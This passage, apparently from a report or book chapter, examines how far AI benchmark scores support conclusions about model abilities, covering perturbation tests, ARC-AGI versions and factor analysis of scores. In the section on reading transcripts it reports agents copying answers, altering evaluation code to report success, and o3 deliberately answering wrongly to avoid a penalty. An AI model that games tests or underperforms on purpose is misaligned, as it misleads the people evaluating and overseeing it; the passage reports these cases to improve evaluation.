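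Beger and colleagues found that accuracy on ConceptARC overstated models' ability to abstract when the puzzle grids were written out as numbers and understated it when the grids were shown as pictures. With numbers, o3 solved 77.1 percent of the puzzles at medium effort, compared with 73 percent for people working from pictures. But even the best models stated the intended rule considerably less often than people did. With pictures, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6 percent, or 29.2 percent if it could run Python code. Yet a substantial share of the rules that models wrote for pictures were the intended ones. The models had trouble applying them, partly because they misjudged the size of the grids.

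These findings depend on people's judgments of which rules count as intended, and they assume that the model used the rule it stated. Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases they checked, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

### Cue-only tests, paired questions and transcripts

The easiest check, and the one that exposed BERT's reliance on cues, is to remove the part of the question that a solver should need. For multiple-choice tests, this usually means showing the model only the answer options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, does this with three strong models and takes a majority vote. If a model scores 40 percent from the options alone and 90 percent with the questions, cues in the options may explain part of its score, but not most of it. The questions can also contain cues.

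When a model answers correctly without seeing the question, that doesn't always mean it has cheated. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models that saw only the options. In one case, a model chose the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen, and it failed after the researchers changed the options to include a gas stove. Other models recalled relevant facts and eliminated impossible answers, which takes knowledge that the test may well be meant to measure. A tester should look at how the model succeeded before discarding the test item.

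Another check is to test the same knowledge in several ways, such as asking the model to define a concept, recognize an example and produce one. *PotARCin* (2026) extends the work on potemkins to the grid puzzles of ARC, the benchmark that inspired ConceptARC. The usual test asks only for the output grid, while PotARCin tests five aspects of each rule, including its definition. Requiring success on all five lowers scores by itself. If a model has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each part right, it gets all five right only 59 percent of the time. PotARCin includes a comparison to separate this effect from real inconsistency, and anyone who writes paired questions needs a similar one. A related check is to change the numbers or wording of a mathematics problem to see whether the ability carries over to new items.

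For agents, the most informative check is to read the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found the answers to security challenges on blogs, copied fixes from a project's later history, or altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. All of these raise a pass-or-fail score as if the agent had solved the task itself. Transcripts can also show that a score understates ability, as when o3 reasoned that it should answer questions wrongly because scoring too well on physics would bring a penalty.

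Their own example is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer while following company policy. They read transcripts with the help of language models, checked the results by hand, and judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty, some because the answer key contradicted the policy. They also measured how often 13 agents would succeed at a task five times out of five. The average rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent once they removed the faulty tasks, which implies a rate of about 2 percent on the faulty ones. Broken tasks would produce a rate that low, but it is also partly a result of the search, which began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Still, another team independently found many of the same faults.

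The transcripts also showed a difference between two agents with similar overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the rules, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but a difference that large would matter to an airline.

Researchers need language models to read thousands of long transcripts, and these models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues recommend defining exactly what counts as the behavior in writing, checking a sample of the model's labels against human judgments, and then comparing how often the behavior occurs in successful and failed attempts. If agents take a shortcut almost only on tasks they fail, it has barely raised their scores. The model reading a transcript also needs the agent's full instructions, because looking up an answer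 online is cheating on one test and good research on another. When an agent's stated reasons conflict with its recorded actions, the actions are better evidence of how it got the answer.

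## Testing the model on changed and successor tasks

Claude's rule about rare colors worked on one row of a ConceptARC puzzle but would have failed on another, so changing the row would have exposed it. Testers can do the same with a whole benchmark by changing the tasks in a known way, running the model again and seeing how much its score drops. This requires no data from real use, so they can check an extrapolation inference before anyone depends on it.

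Some changes take the model much further from the original tasks than others. The table runs from the smallest change to the largest.

| Change | What stays the same | What a lower score may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The question and its answer | The model relied on the exact wording |
| New numbers | The method of solution | The model remembered answers |
| Freshly written items | The kind of problem | The model had seen the old items, or its developers had tuned it to them |
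| A changed method | Most of the wording | The model applies familiar methods without checking that they fit |
| A new format | Only the ability that both tests target | The old score does not carry over to other tasks that need the ability |

Rewording tasks, changing their numbers or writing new items mostly tests generalization, because the tasks are still the same kind as the benchmark's. Changing the method or format tests extrapolation. In every case, a lower score may also just mean that the new tasks are harder.

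### Rewording, new numbers and fresh items

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports how rewording affected the scores of 23 models on MMLU, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD and the medical benchmark AMEGA. On MMLU, changing the vocabulary lowered the scores of 22 models by more than chance would explain. Changing the sentence structure did less damage. Larger models lost more than smaller ones on MMLU but less on the other two benchmarks, so size alone doesn't make a model robust to rewording.

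Even a perfect benchmark score doesn't show how sensitive a model is to paraphrase. In the 2026 workshop paper *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, Paul compares two models that both scored 100 percent and finds that one was about 40 times as sensitive as the other.

Changing the numbers in a problem can show that a model has memorized the answer. MATH is a set of competition problems with one part for training and another for testing. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) made small changes, mostly to the numbers, in 279 of the hardest MATH problems, so that the old method still worked but gave a different answer. An older model, MetaMath-13B, solved 32.3 percent of the originals from the training part but only 7.3 percent of the changed versions. On problems from the testing part, it scored 5.2 percent before the changes and 7.8 percent after. The model had probably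 memorized many of the training answers without learning much about how to reach them.

The best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times. It also includes versions with two extra conditions, such as a discount on large bills, and versions with a detail that looks relevant but isn't.

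| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers lowered Gemma2-9b-it's score by about 8 points and hardly changed GPT-4o's. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination. They also found the variation in scores among the 50 versions striking, and suggested that models match patterns they have seen instead of reasoning formally.

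Chance alone could produce this much variation. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points across the versions, while a model with an independent 79 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The drops are also uncertain, because each original score comes from only 100 problems. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, who had criticized their analysis.

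Chance can't explain the effect of adding irrelevant details to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. These errors are good evidence of a weakness in those models, but Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test people, who might also assume that a detail in a math problem is there for a reason.

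In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test set modelled on GSM8K, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They had people write new problems after seeing three GSM8K examples, and discarded any problem for which a second solver got a different answer. The final set, GSM1k, contains the 1,205 of 2,108 problems that passed this and further checks.

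Models scored up to 8 percent lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower. The leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorized part of it.

A model that had memorized some of the test could still have learned to solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 percent lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues think Mistral is unlikely to have kept the test out of the training data for only its largest model, so they lean toward the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

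Later models have lost less accuracy when problems are changed slightly. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the numbers in MATH problems cut models' scores by 58 to 80 percent. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues later found no drop that large in the newer models they tested, and o1-mini's score rose from 94.3 percent on the original problems to 95.0 percent on the slightly changed ones. By 2024 the leading models were already solving about 95 percent of GSM8K, so changing the numbers in its problems can reveal little about the models of 2026.

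### Changing the method

For a second set of problems, Huang and colleagues had PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds change a few words so that the original method no longer worked. In one original, three of ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random, and the probability that they are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the changed version, the three give presentations in a fixed order, and the second presenter has to be sitting next to both of the others. The answer is then 1/36, because the second presenter must have the middle seat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about three of its ten mistakes, it reduced the problem to the original and answered 1/12.

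All 18 models did worse on the problems that needed a new method. For example, o1-mini fell from 94.3 to 78.5 percent and GPT-4o from 67.0 to 39.4. But these problems were also harder, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that making the original method impossible makes a problem more complex.

To find out how much of the drop came from misapplied methods, Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's failures on problems whose easier versions it had solved. They attributed 40 percent of these failures to memorized methods or assumptions that no longer fit. If that share is right, misapplied methods account for roughly 6 of the 16 points that o1-mini lost, though 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The other failures came from mistakes that any harder problem causes, such as algebra slips and missed cases.

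Another of their experiments controls for difficulty. They showed the models each original problem with its solution, then asked the changed version. This fixed many of the large models' mistakes but also made them fail many changed problems they had solved without seeing the original. The changed problems were equally hard both times, so difficulty can't explain the new failures. Some answers might have differed between runs anyway, but the most likely explanation for most new failures is that the old solution misled the models.

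### Separating difficulty from failure to carry over

Human scores on the old and new tasks can show how much of a model's drop to expect from difficulty alone. Suppose people solve 90 percent of the old tasks and 80 percent of the new ones. In the simple model that Recht and colleagues used for image classifiers, that drop corresponds to a shift of 0.44 on the normal curve (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.8)). With the same shift, a language model that solved 95 percent of the old tasks should solve about 89 percent of the new ones. If it solves only 70 percent, the remaining 19 points need another explanation, such as a shortcut that no longer works.

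Zhang and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of their new problems to that of GSM8K before comparing models. Because large numbers are harder for language models, the researchers discarded new problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. They then gave 14 people 15 minutes on each set. On average, the participants solved 4.36 of the new problems and 4.07 of the GSM8K problems. In another check, people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one. They picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing.

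Models can also help check whether the two sets are equally difficult. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B were trained on data older than GSM8K, so they can't have learned from it, and each scored about the same on both sets. Fourteen people solving four problems each could easily miss a small difference in difficulty. But the leading models scored almost as well on the new problems, which would be surprising if those problems were much harder.

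Matching tests by human results works only if people and models find the same things hard. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on abstract puzzles, describes findings that how hard a task was for people did not correlate with how hard it was for AI systems. So two tests on which people score equally may not be equally hard for a model. If a model's score falls and people's scores don't, the cause might be a missing ability or something as minor as the way the test presents the tasks.

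Matching the difficulty of old and new tasks is hardest when the format is new, because the tasks have little in common. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, one of the models in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, scored 85.6 percent on an earlier test of following instructions. This score makes it less likely that such models struggled with invented languages simply because they ignored the instructions. The tasks may still have been harder than those on the older benchmarks.

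### The ARC-AGI series

ARC-AGI has had three versions, so it provides repeated evidence of how models perform on a successor test. The computer scientist François Chollet published version 1 in 2019. Its puzzles use colored grids, like those in ConceptARC, and each has its own rule. Official scores come from puzzles that are not public. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

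Version 2, from March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a version 1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve a version 2 puzzle, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games without instructions.

A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on version 1 of ARC-AGI in December 2024, and the model OpenAI released the following April scored about 53 percent at its medium reasoning setting. In May 2025, ARC Prize reported that o3 scored 3.0 percent on version 2.

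| Date | System | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Best competition entry | 1 | about 20% |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 1 | 53.5% |
| May 2025 | o3 | 2 | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | 2 | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 31%, or 54% with an added harness |
| September 2026 | Score in OpenAI's own table | 2 | 95.0% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.50% |
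| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 3 | 62.7% |

Version 3 percentages measure something different from the others. On versions 1 and 2, the score is the share of puzzles solved. On version 3, a model that finishes a level gets

(human actions / model's actions)²

up to a cap, so a model that takes twice as many actions as a good human player gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and the first of five is worth one-fifteenth of the game. Claude Opus 4.6's 0.50 percent is what a model would get if it finished only the first level of every game and took nearly four times as many actions as a person.

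The models were failing, although squaring makes their scores look worse. The ARC Prize Foundation stops a model when it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level. A model that finished every level just before that limit would score about 4 percent, and no model on the launch leaderboard came close to that score.

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100 percent of the games describes what the testers could do as a group, and a typical person would finish fewer. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation accepted a game if at least two of them finished it.

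### What a fall and a quick recovery mean

o3 scored low on version 2, and a different model later scored high. The low score shows that o3's ability on version 1 puzzles did not carry over to version 2, and the later model's success doesn't change that. The later success does show that the low score did not mark a lasting limit of language models. The launch scores on version 3 did not mark one either.

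One explanation for the recovery is that later models gained the ability that earlier ones lacked. The ARC Prize Foundation attributes the first real progress on version 1 to models that reason before answering. It regards the rise on version 2 as part of the same advance that made AI coding tools widely useful. If that is right, models with higher scores should also do better on other unfamiliar problems.

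Developers may also have trained their models for the test, deliberately or not. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own color code in its reasoning, writing that green was 3 and magenta was 6. The prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colors, so the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data. Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't fully prevent this, because a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then check the solutions and train on the correct ones. Chollet and colleagues believe that this familiarity has raised scores on both grid versions, but say they can't measure by how much.

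Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories. A high version 2 score would be strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules if it had never encountered such puzzles, but after training on millions of similar puzzles, the same score mostly shows that it can solve puzzles of that type.

Version 3 provides some evidence that the models of early 2026 had not gained a general ability to work out new rules. They started below 1 percent, and one might expect models with that ability to start well above zero. But version 3 also requires a player to explore, remember and discover the goal, so a model could have become better at working out rules and still have failed.

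The launch scores were also low partly by design. Chollet and colleagues say they look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and build new versions as AI improves. Failure on such tasks shows that the models lack something most people have, but not how often they would fail on new tasks that weren't chosen for being hard for AI.

The rise on version 3 is better evidence of general improvement than the rise on version 2. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones, and it tries to keep specially prepared systems off its main leaderboard. Its tests had shown that preparing for some games can help very little on others. With a harness that researchers had developed on a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but stayed at 0 on another. A developer could still train a model on similar invented games, so the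 precautions don't rule out special preparation as the reason for the rise.

### Whether rankings survive when scores fall

Paul proposes a general rule that models should stay in the same order when a change preserves the structure of the tasks, and that scores should collapse when it alters that structure. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* also treats rank as relevant to comparing methods and the level of a score as relevant to assessing a particular model.

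There is fairly good evidence that model rankings stay similar when questions are reworded. Paul reports a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions. A τ of 1 means the order is unchanged, and 0.9 means 95 percent of pairs of models keep their order. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* changed sentence structure and found a τ of 0.99 on MMLU but 0.87 on SQuAD and AMEGA, where about one pair in 15 swapped places.

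Paul's evidence for collapse is weaker. The main example is a fall from 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but the two scores appear to come from different systems. The 0.37 percent matches the launch score of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which the foundation revised to 0.40 in April. The 84.6 percent appears to belong to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at much greater length. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words), while Gemini 3 Pro used 96.

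Paul's two figures also measure different things. One is the share of puzzles solved and the other is based on squared efficiency, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the drop. A proper comparison would probably still show a very large drop, because the best score on version 3 at launch was 0.50 percent.

Paul's other example is a drop from 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro, though the models ranked in the same order. A model that scores 93.9 percent on the older benchmark must have passed at least 50 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found faulty, perhaps because it remembered the original fixes. Contamination may therefore explain part of the drop, as may harder tasks or the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

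*MATH-Perturb* tests the rule more fairly, because every changed problem has an original and the same models attempted both. Every model scored lower on the problems changed to need a new method, but none of the 18 moved more than three places in the ranking. The order was fairly easy to preserve because the original scores were spread widely, from 13 to 94 percent. It was less secure among the best models, where o1-mini's lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from five problems on the originals to one on the problems that needed a new method.

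Rankings can shift much more when the new tasks are not variants of the old ones. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on commonsense benchmarks and on tasks closer to practical use. Models typically moved six or seven places, and the top three on one list were rarely the top three on the other. The leader on a commonsense benchmark could easily be the wrong choice for one of the more practical tasks.

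## Using other benchmarks as evidence

Despite reversals like these, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others. Kearns reviews two earlier studies of this pattern. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56 in a group of 29 language models, and 0.73 in a group of 591 models that took a different set of tests. (A correlation of 0 means two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly.) This is the best general argument for extrapolating from a benchmark, because if abilities rise and fall together, a high score on one test is some evidence about all the others, including tests that nobody has run.

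### Factor analysis on a small table

Suppose five invented models take two mathematics benchmarks and two benchmarks of agent work, one with office tasks and one with tasks on websites.

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | Office tasks | Web tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | 44 | 33 | 37 | 40 |
| B | 43 | 47 | 56 | 54 | 50 |
| C | 62 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 64 | 66 | 77 | 73 | 70 |
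| E | 85 | 85 | 74 | 76 | 80 |

Scores on algebra and geometry have a correlation of 0.98, and scores on office and web tasks have a correlation of 0.99. Correlations between a mathematics benchmark and an agent benchmark are lower, from 0.73 to 0.89, but still strong.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain correlations like these. With a single factor, the model is

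xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where xᵢ is how far a language model's score on benchmark *i* is from that benchmark's average, g is the language model's position on the factor, λᵢ is the loading, as in the earlier equation for test items, and eᵢ is whatever is left over.

In this table, a model's average score is a good stand-in for its position on the factor. Model A averages 40, so it would score 40 on everything if only the factor mattered. Its actual scores differ from that by +6, +4, −7 and −3. Model D's differ from its average by −6, −4, +7 and +3. A and E score above their averages in mathematics, while B and D do so in agent work. A second factor contrasting mathematics with agent work would account for most of these differences.

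To measure how much each factor matters, we square each score's distance from its benchmark's average (60 on all four) and add up the squares, which gives 4,440. Differences between the models' averages account for 4,000 of this total, or 90 percent. The contrast between mathematics and agent work accounts for 9 percent, and the last 1 percent is noise. When one factor accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks, researchers call it a general factor.

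Even when benchmarks share a strong general factor, a model's score on one can differ greatly from what its scores on the others would predict. Model A beats model B by 3 points on algebra and loses by 17 on web tasks, although the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.83.

Researchers also use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most total variation. Factor analysis is meant to explain only the variation that benchmarks share, and it leaves variation specific to one benchmark, such as the effect of an odd prompt, in a residual term. A share of "total variance" in one study therefore can't be compared with a share of "common variance" in another.

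Psychologists check whether tests of the same ability correlate with one another, which is called *convergent validity*, and whether they correlate less with tests of other abilities, which is called *discriminant validity*. The invented table shows both patterns. If algebra scores had correlated as strongly with office scores as with geometry scores, the table would have given no reason to treat mathematical ability as separate from general ability.

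### Two explanations of the general factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, and the weights are fairly even. Among the benchmarks that make up most of the component, the weights range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA's science questions. These figures are approximate because many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models.

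The second component is only slightly larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weight to benchmarks of agent tasks, such as using a computer or doing a simulated company's office work, and negative weight to video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that rank highest on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI. This component resembles the contrast between mathematics and agent work in the invented table.

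Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and scores rise together because developers work on each one separately to meet customer demand for all of them.

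Both explanations fit the existing scores, but they predict different results on a task that no developer has prepared for. The model with the higher general score should do better on that task if the deep explanation is right, but the score gives no reason to expect this if the contingent explanation is right. The truth could easily be in between, with some abilities carrying over to new tasks and others needing their own training.

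Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data is stronger evidence, though training on this data might also improve performance on other tasks.

A direct test would take an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data and check whether its scores follow the general component. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks that the top models fail also attract more attention, which biases the choice of benchmark. The ARC-AGI-3 games were a promising candidate, but the launch scores were so close to zero that there was very little variation to correlate with anything.

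### Allowing for model size

A general factor might mostly reflect model size rather than an ability, because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns investigated this using 4,395 openly available models and 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, on skills such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In a plain factor model, the main factor accounted for 72 percent of the common variance. Model size explained about 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor.

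Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size. In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences a language model's abilities, and those abilities influence its scores. Scores follow S-shaped curves that start at the level of random guessing. With this approach, Kearns finds three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the common variance. The largest relates most to simple counting and parsing, the next to tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the smallest to problems that require tracking over several steps.

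The S-shaped curves, rather than the inclusion of size, seem to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns fitted a version with the curves but without size, its three main factors had almost the same shares (41, 37 and 14 percent). The tasks also remained correlated after he removed the part of each score that size predicts, although the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

A factor that closely tracks model size could still reflect a real ability that larger models have more of. Older children do better than younger ones at both reading and arithmetic, so the two sets of scores correlate across a school, though the tests still measure reading and arithmetic. To learn whether good readers also tend to be good at arithmetic, a teacher should compare children of the same age. Similarly, someone choosing among models of similar size needs to know whether the benchmark scores correlate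 among models of that size.

Kearns then tested whether the factors could predict scores on a task he had left out. For each of the 19 tasks, he fitted the prediction to the lowest 80 percent of scores and used it to predict the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16 for his structured model, 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components, and 3.56 for size alone.

The improvement over principal components is weak evidence for the structured model, because it is not statistically significant (p = 0.64) and about 70 percent of it comes from one task, which tests the order of events in time. The improvement over size alone is much more convincing, since it appears in all 19 tasks. Scores on other tasks clearly contain information that size does not. However, the tasks Kearns left out came from the same benchmark as the rest and also used multiple-choice questions, so they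 only test extrapolation to similar tasks.

### Release dates and economic benchmarks

Leading developers mostly don't publish the size of their models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. Zhu took the data from a leaderboard on which the company Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness. On July 6, 2026, 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) had scores on enough of the 12 benchmarks to be included. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had all 12 scores.

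Four of the benchmarks are called "economic" because their tasks resemble paid work. In GDPval, for example, judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and in τ³-Banking an agent handles requests at a bank. To find out whether these four measure something that a general index misses, Zhu set the following tests before analyzing the data.

| Test | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor holds over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Passed |
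| Release date explains at least 30% of the differences on that factor, and more than on any other | 50.5% | Passed |
| Adjusting for release date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
| After that adjustment, the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own | The selection rule kept only one factor | Failed |
| Several factors predict held-out economic scores better than one general index | Better overall and clearly so on three of four benchmarks | Passed with linear methods |

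Zhu made the plan public only after collecting the data. Computer records show that the plan existed 59 minutes before the collection, but they are weaker evidence than a public registration would be.

Missing the 15-point threshold by a tenth of a point means little by itself. The 95 percent interval for the adjustment runs from a 5-point rise in the factor's share to a 33-point fall, so we can't tell from the data whether release date matters this much. Zhu also admits choosing 15 points because of a misreading of Kearns's results.

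The 74.5 percent can mislead too, because it depends on the number of factors. Zhu compared each factor with what random data of the same size would produce, and only one was large enough to keep. A single factor holds 100 percent of the common variance by definition, so Zhu calculated the 74.5 percent from a three-factor solution that none of the usual rules recommended. The first principal component doesn't depend on that choice, and it also accounts for most of the variance, 79.4 percent of the total.

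In the last test, Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77 percent of the variance in the economic scores. Replacing the average with three factors raised this to 81 percent, a small gain but one that chance would not easily explain.

The gain depends on the prediction method. It appeared with two linear methods, which multiply each input by a weight and add the results. With two methods that use decision trees, which repeatedly split the models into groups, the three factors predicted less accurately than the average did on all four economic benchmarks. The linear results deserve more weight, because the tree methods were less accurate than the linear ones even with the average as their input, and 96 configurations are not many for them to learn from. The gain is still uncertain because it reverses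 with the tree methods.

A dimension can be too weak to stand out from random data and still improve a forecast, so several factors can predict better even though the economic benchmarks don't form a separate one. In the invented table, the contrast between mathematics and agent work accounts for only 9 percent of the variation, yet office scores alone predict web scores better than the average of the other three benchmarks does.

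Zhu's extra factors also improved the predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so they are not evidence of a special ability for economic work. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, the inputs still included the other three. Leaving out all four would show how well academic benchmarks predict economic ones, but Zhu did not test this.

### Whether the labels separate abilities

If benchmarks labeled "reasoning" measure reasoning, their rankings of models should agree more with each other than with the rankings from benchmarks labeled "knowledge". Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Among the rest, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as benchmarks with the same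 label agreed with each other. Summarization was the only one of the four capability labels whose benchmarks formed a separate group.

Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted whether held-out answers were correct, once with a single ability for each model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that a correct answer had received a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Separate abilities raised this chance by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. A model's "reasoning" score and its "knowledge" score therefore seem to provide much the same information.

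This method does find differences when they are large. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that do well on refusal tend to do badly on over-refusal. Using separate abilities improved the predictions for these pairs by 0.062.

Safety benchmarks with the same label often give conflicting results. Two benchmarks for bias, refusal or detecting unsafe content sometimes rank models in unrelated or even opposite orders. The benchmarks may be poor tests, or a word like "bias" may cover several kinds of behavior that aren't correlated. Either way, a good score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

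The design of a benchmark can matter more than its subject. Results for gender and race within the same bias benchmark agreed more closely than results for gender from different benchmarks. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the top models on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on text-completion items about the same religion. Anyone extrapolating from one test to another should therefore compare their formats as well as their topics.

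Desai and colleagues also examined BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy had an average correlation with reasoning benchmarks that was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

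The finding is a good reason to doubt that BBQ accuracy measures bias, but it doesn't establish that BBQ measures reasoning. Bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that almost any test with right answers might correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks. A strong general factor raises the correlations between all capability benchmarks, which makes smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge harder to see.

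### Whether commonsense scores add anything

Scores on a benchmark might agree with scores on a target task only because both reflect a model's general ability. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* tested for this with 23 open models from six older families, including Llama 3 and Pythia. It scored the models on four commonsense benchmarks and on eight tasks that apply common sense in context, such as recognizing sarcasm or working out what a character wrongly believes. To measure general ability, it also tested them on grammar, science and other academic subjects.

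Some commonsense benchmarks correlated strongly with some of the tasks. But once the analysis controlled for model size, model family and scores on the general tests, none of the correlations was statistically significant. With only 23 models and so many controls, the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

A more practical test used five of the families to predict the scores of the sixth. On the task about false beliefs, forecasts from size and general tests alone were worse than guessing the average for every model. With commonsense scores added, the forecasts explained 48 percent of the variance in accuracy. On TRIP, a test of whether everyday actions are physically plausible, adding those scores raised the share explained from 4 to 45 percent. They helped less consistently on four other tasks. For sarcasm and for a test of what speakers feel, forecasts that included commonsense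 scores were still worse than guessing the average.

These failures don't show that the abilities are unrelated. The test of speakers' feelings had only 31 items, so each model's score had a standard error of up to 9 points, and such noise weakens any correlation. But the labels didn't help predict where the scores would carry over. Social benchmarks didn't reliably predict social tasks, and overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from the same area than with tasks from other areas.

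### Forecasts and their errors

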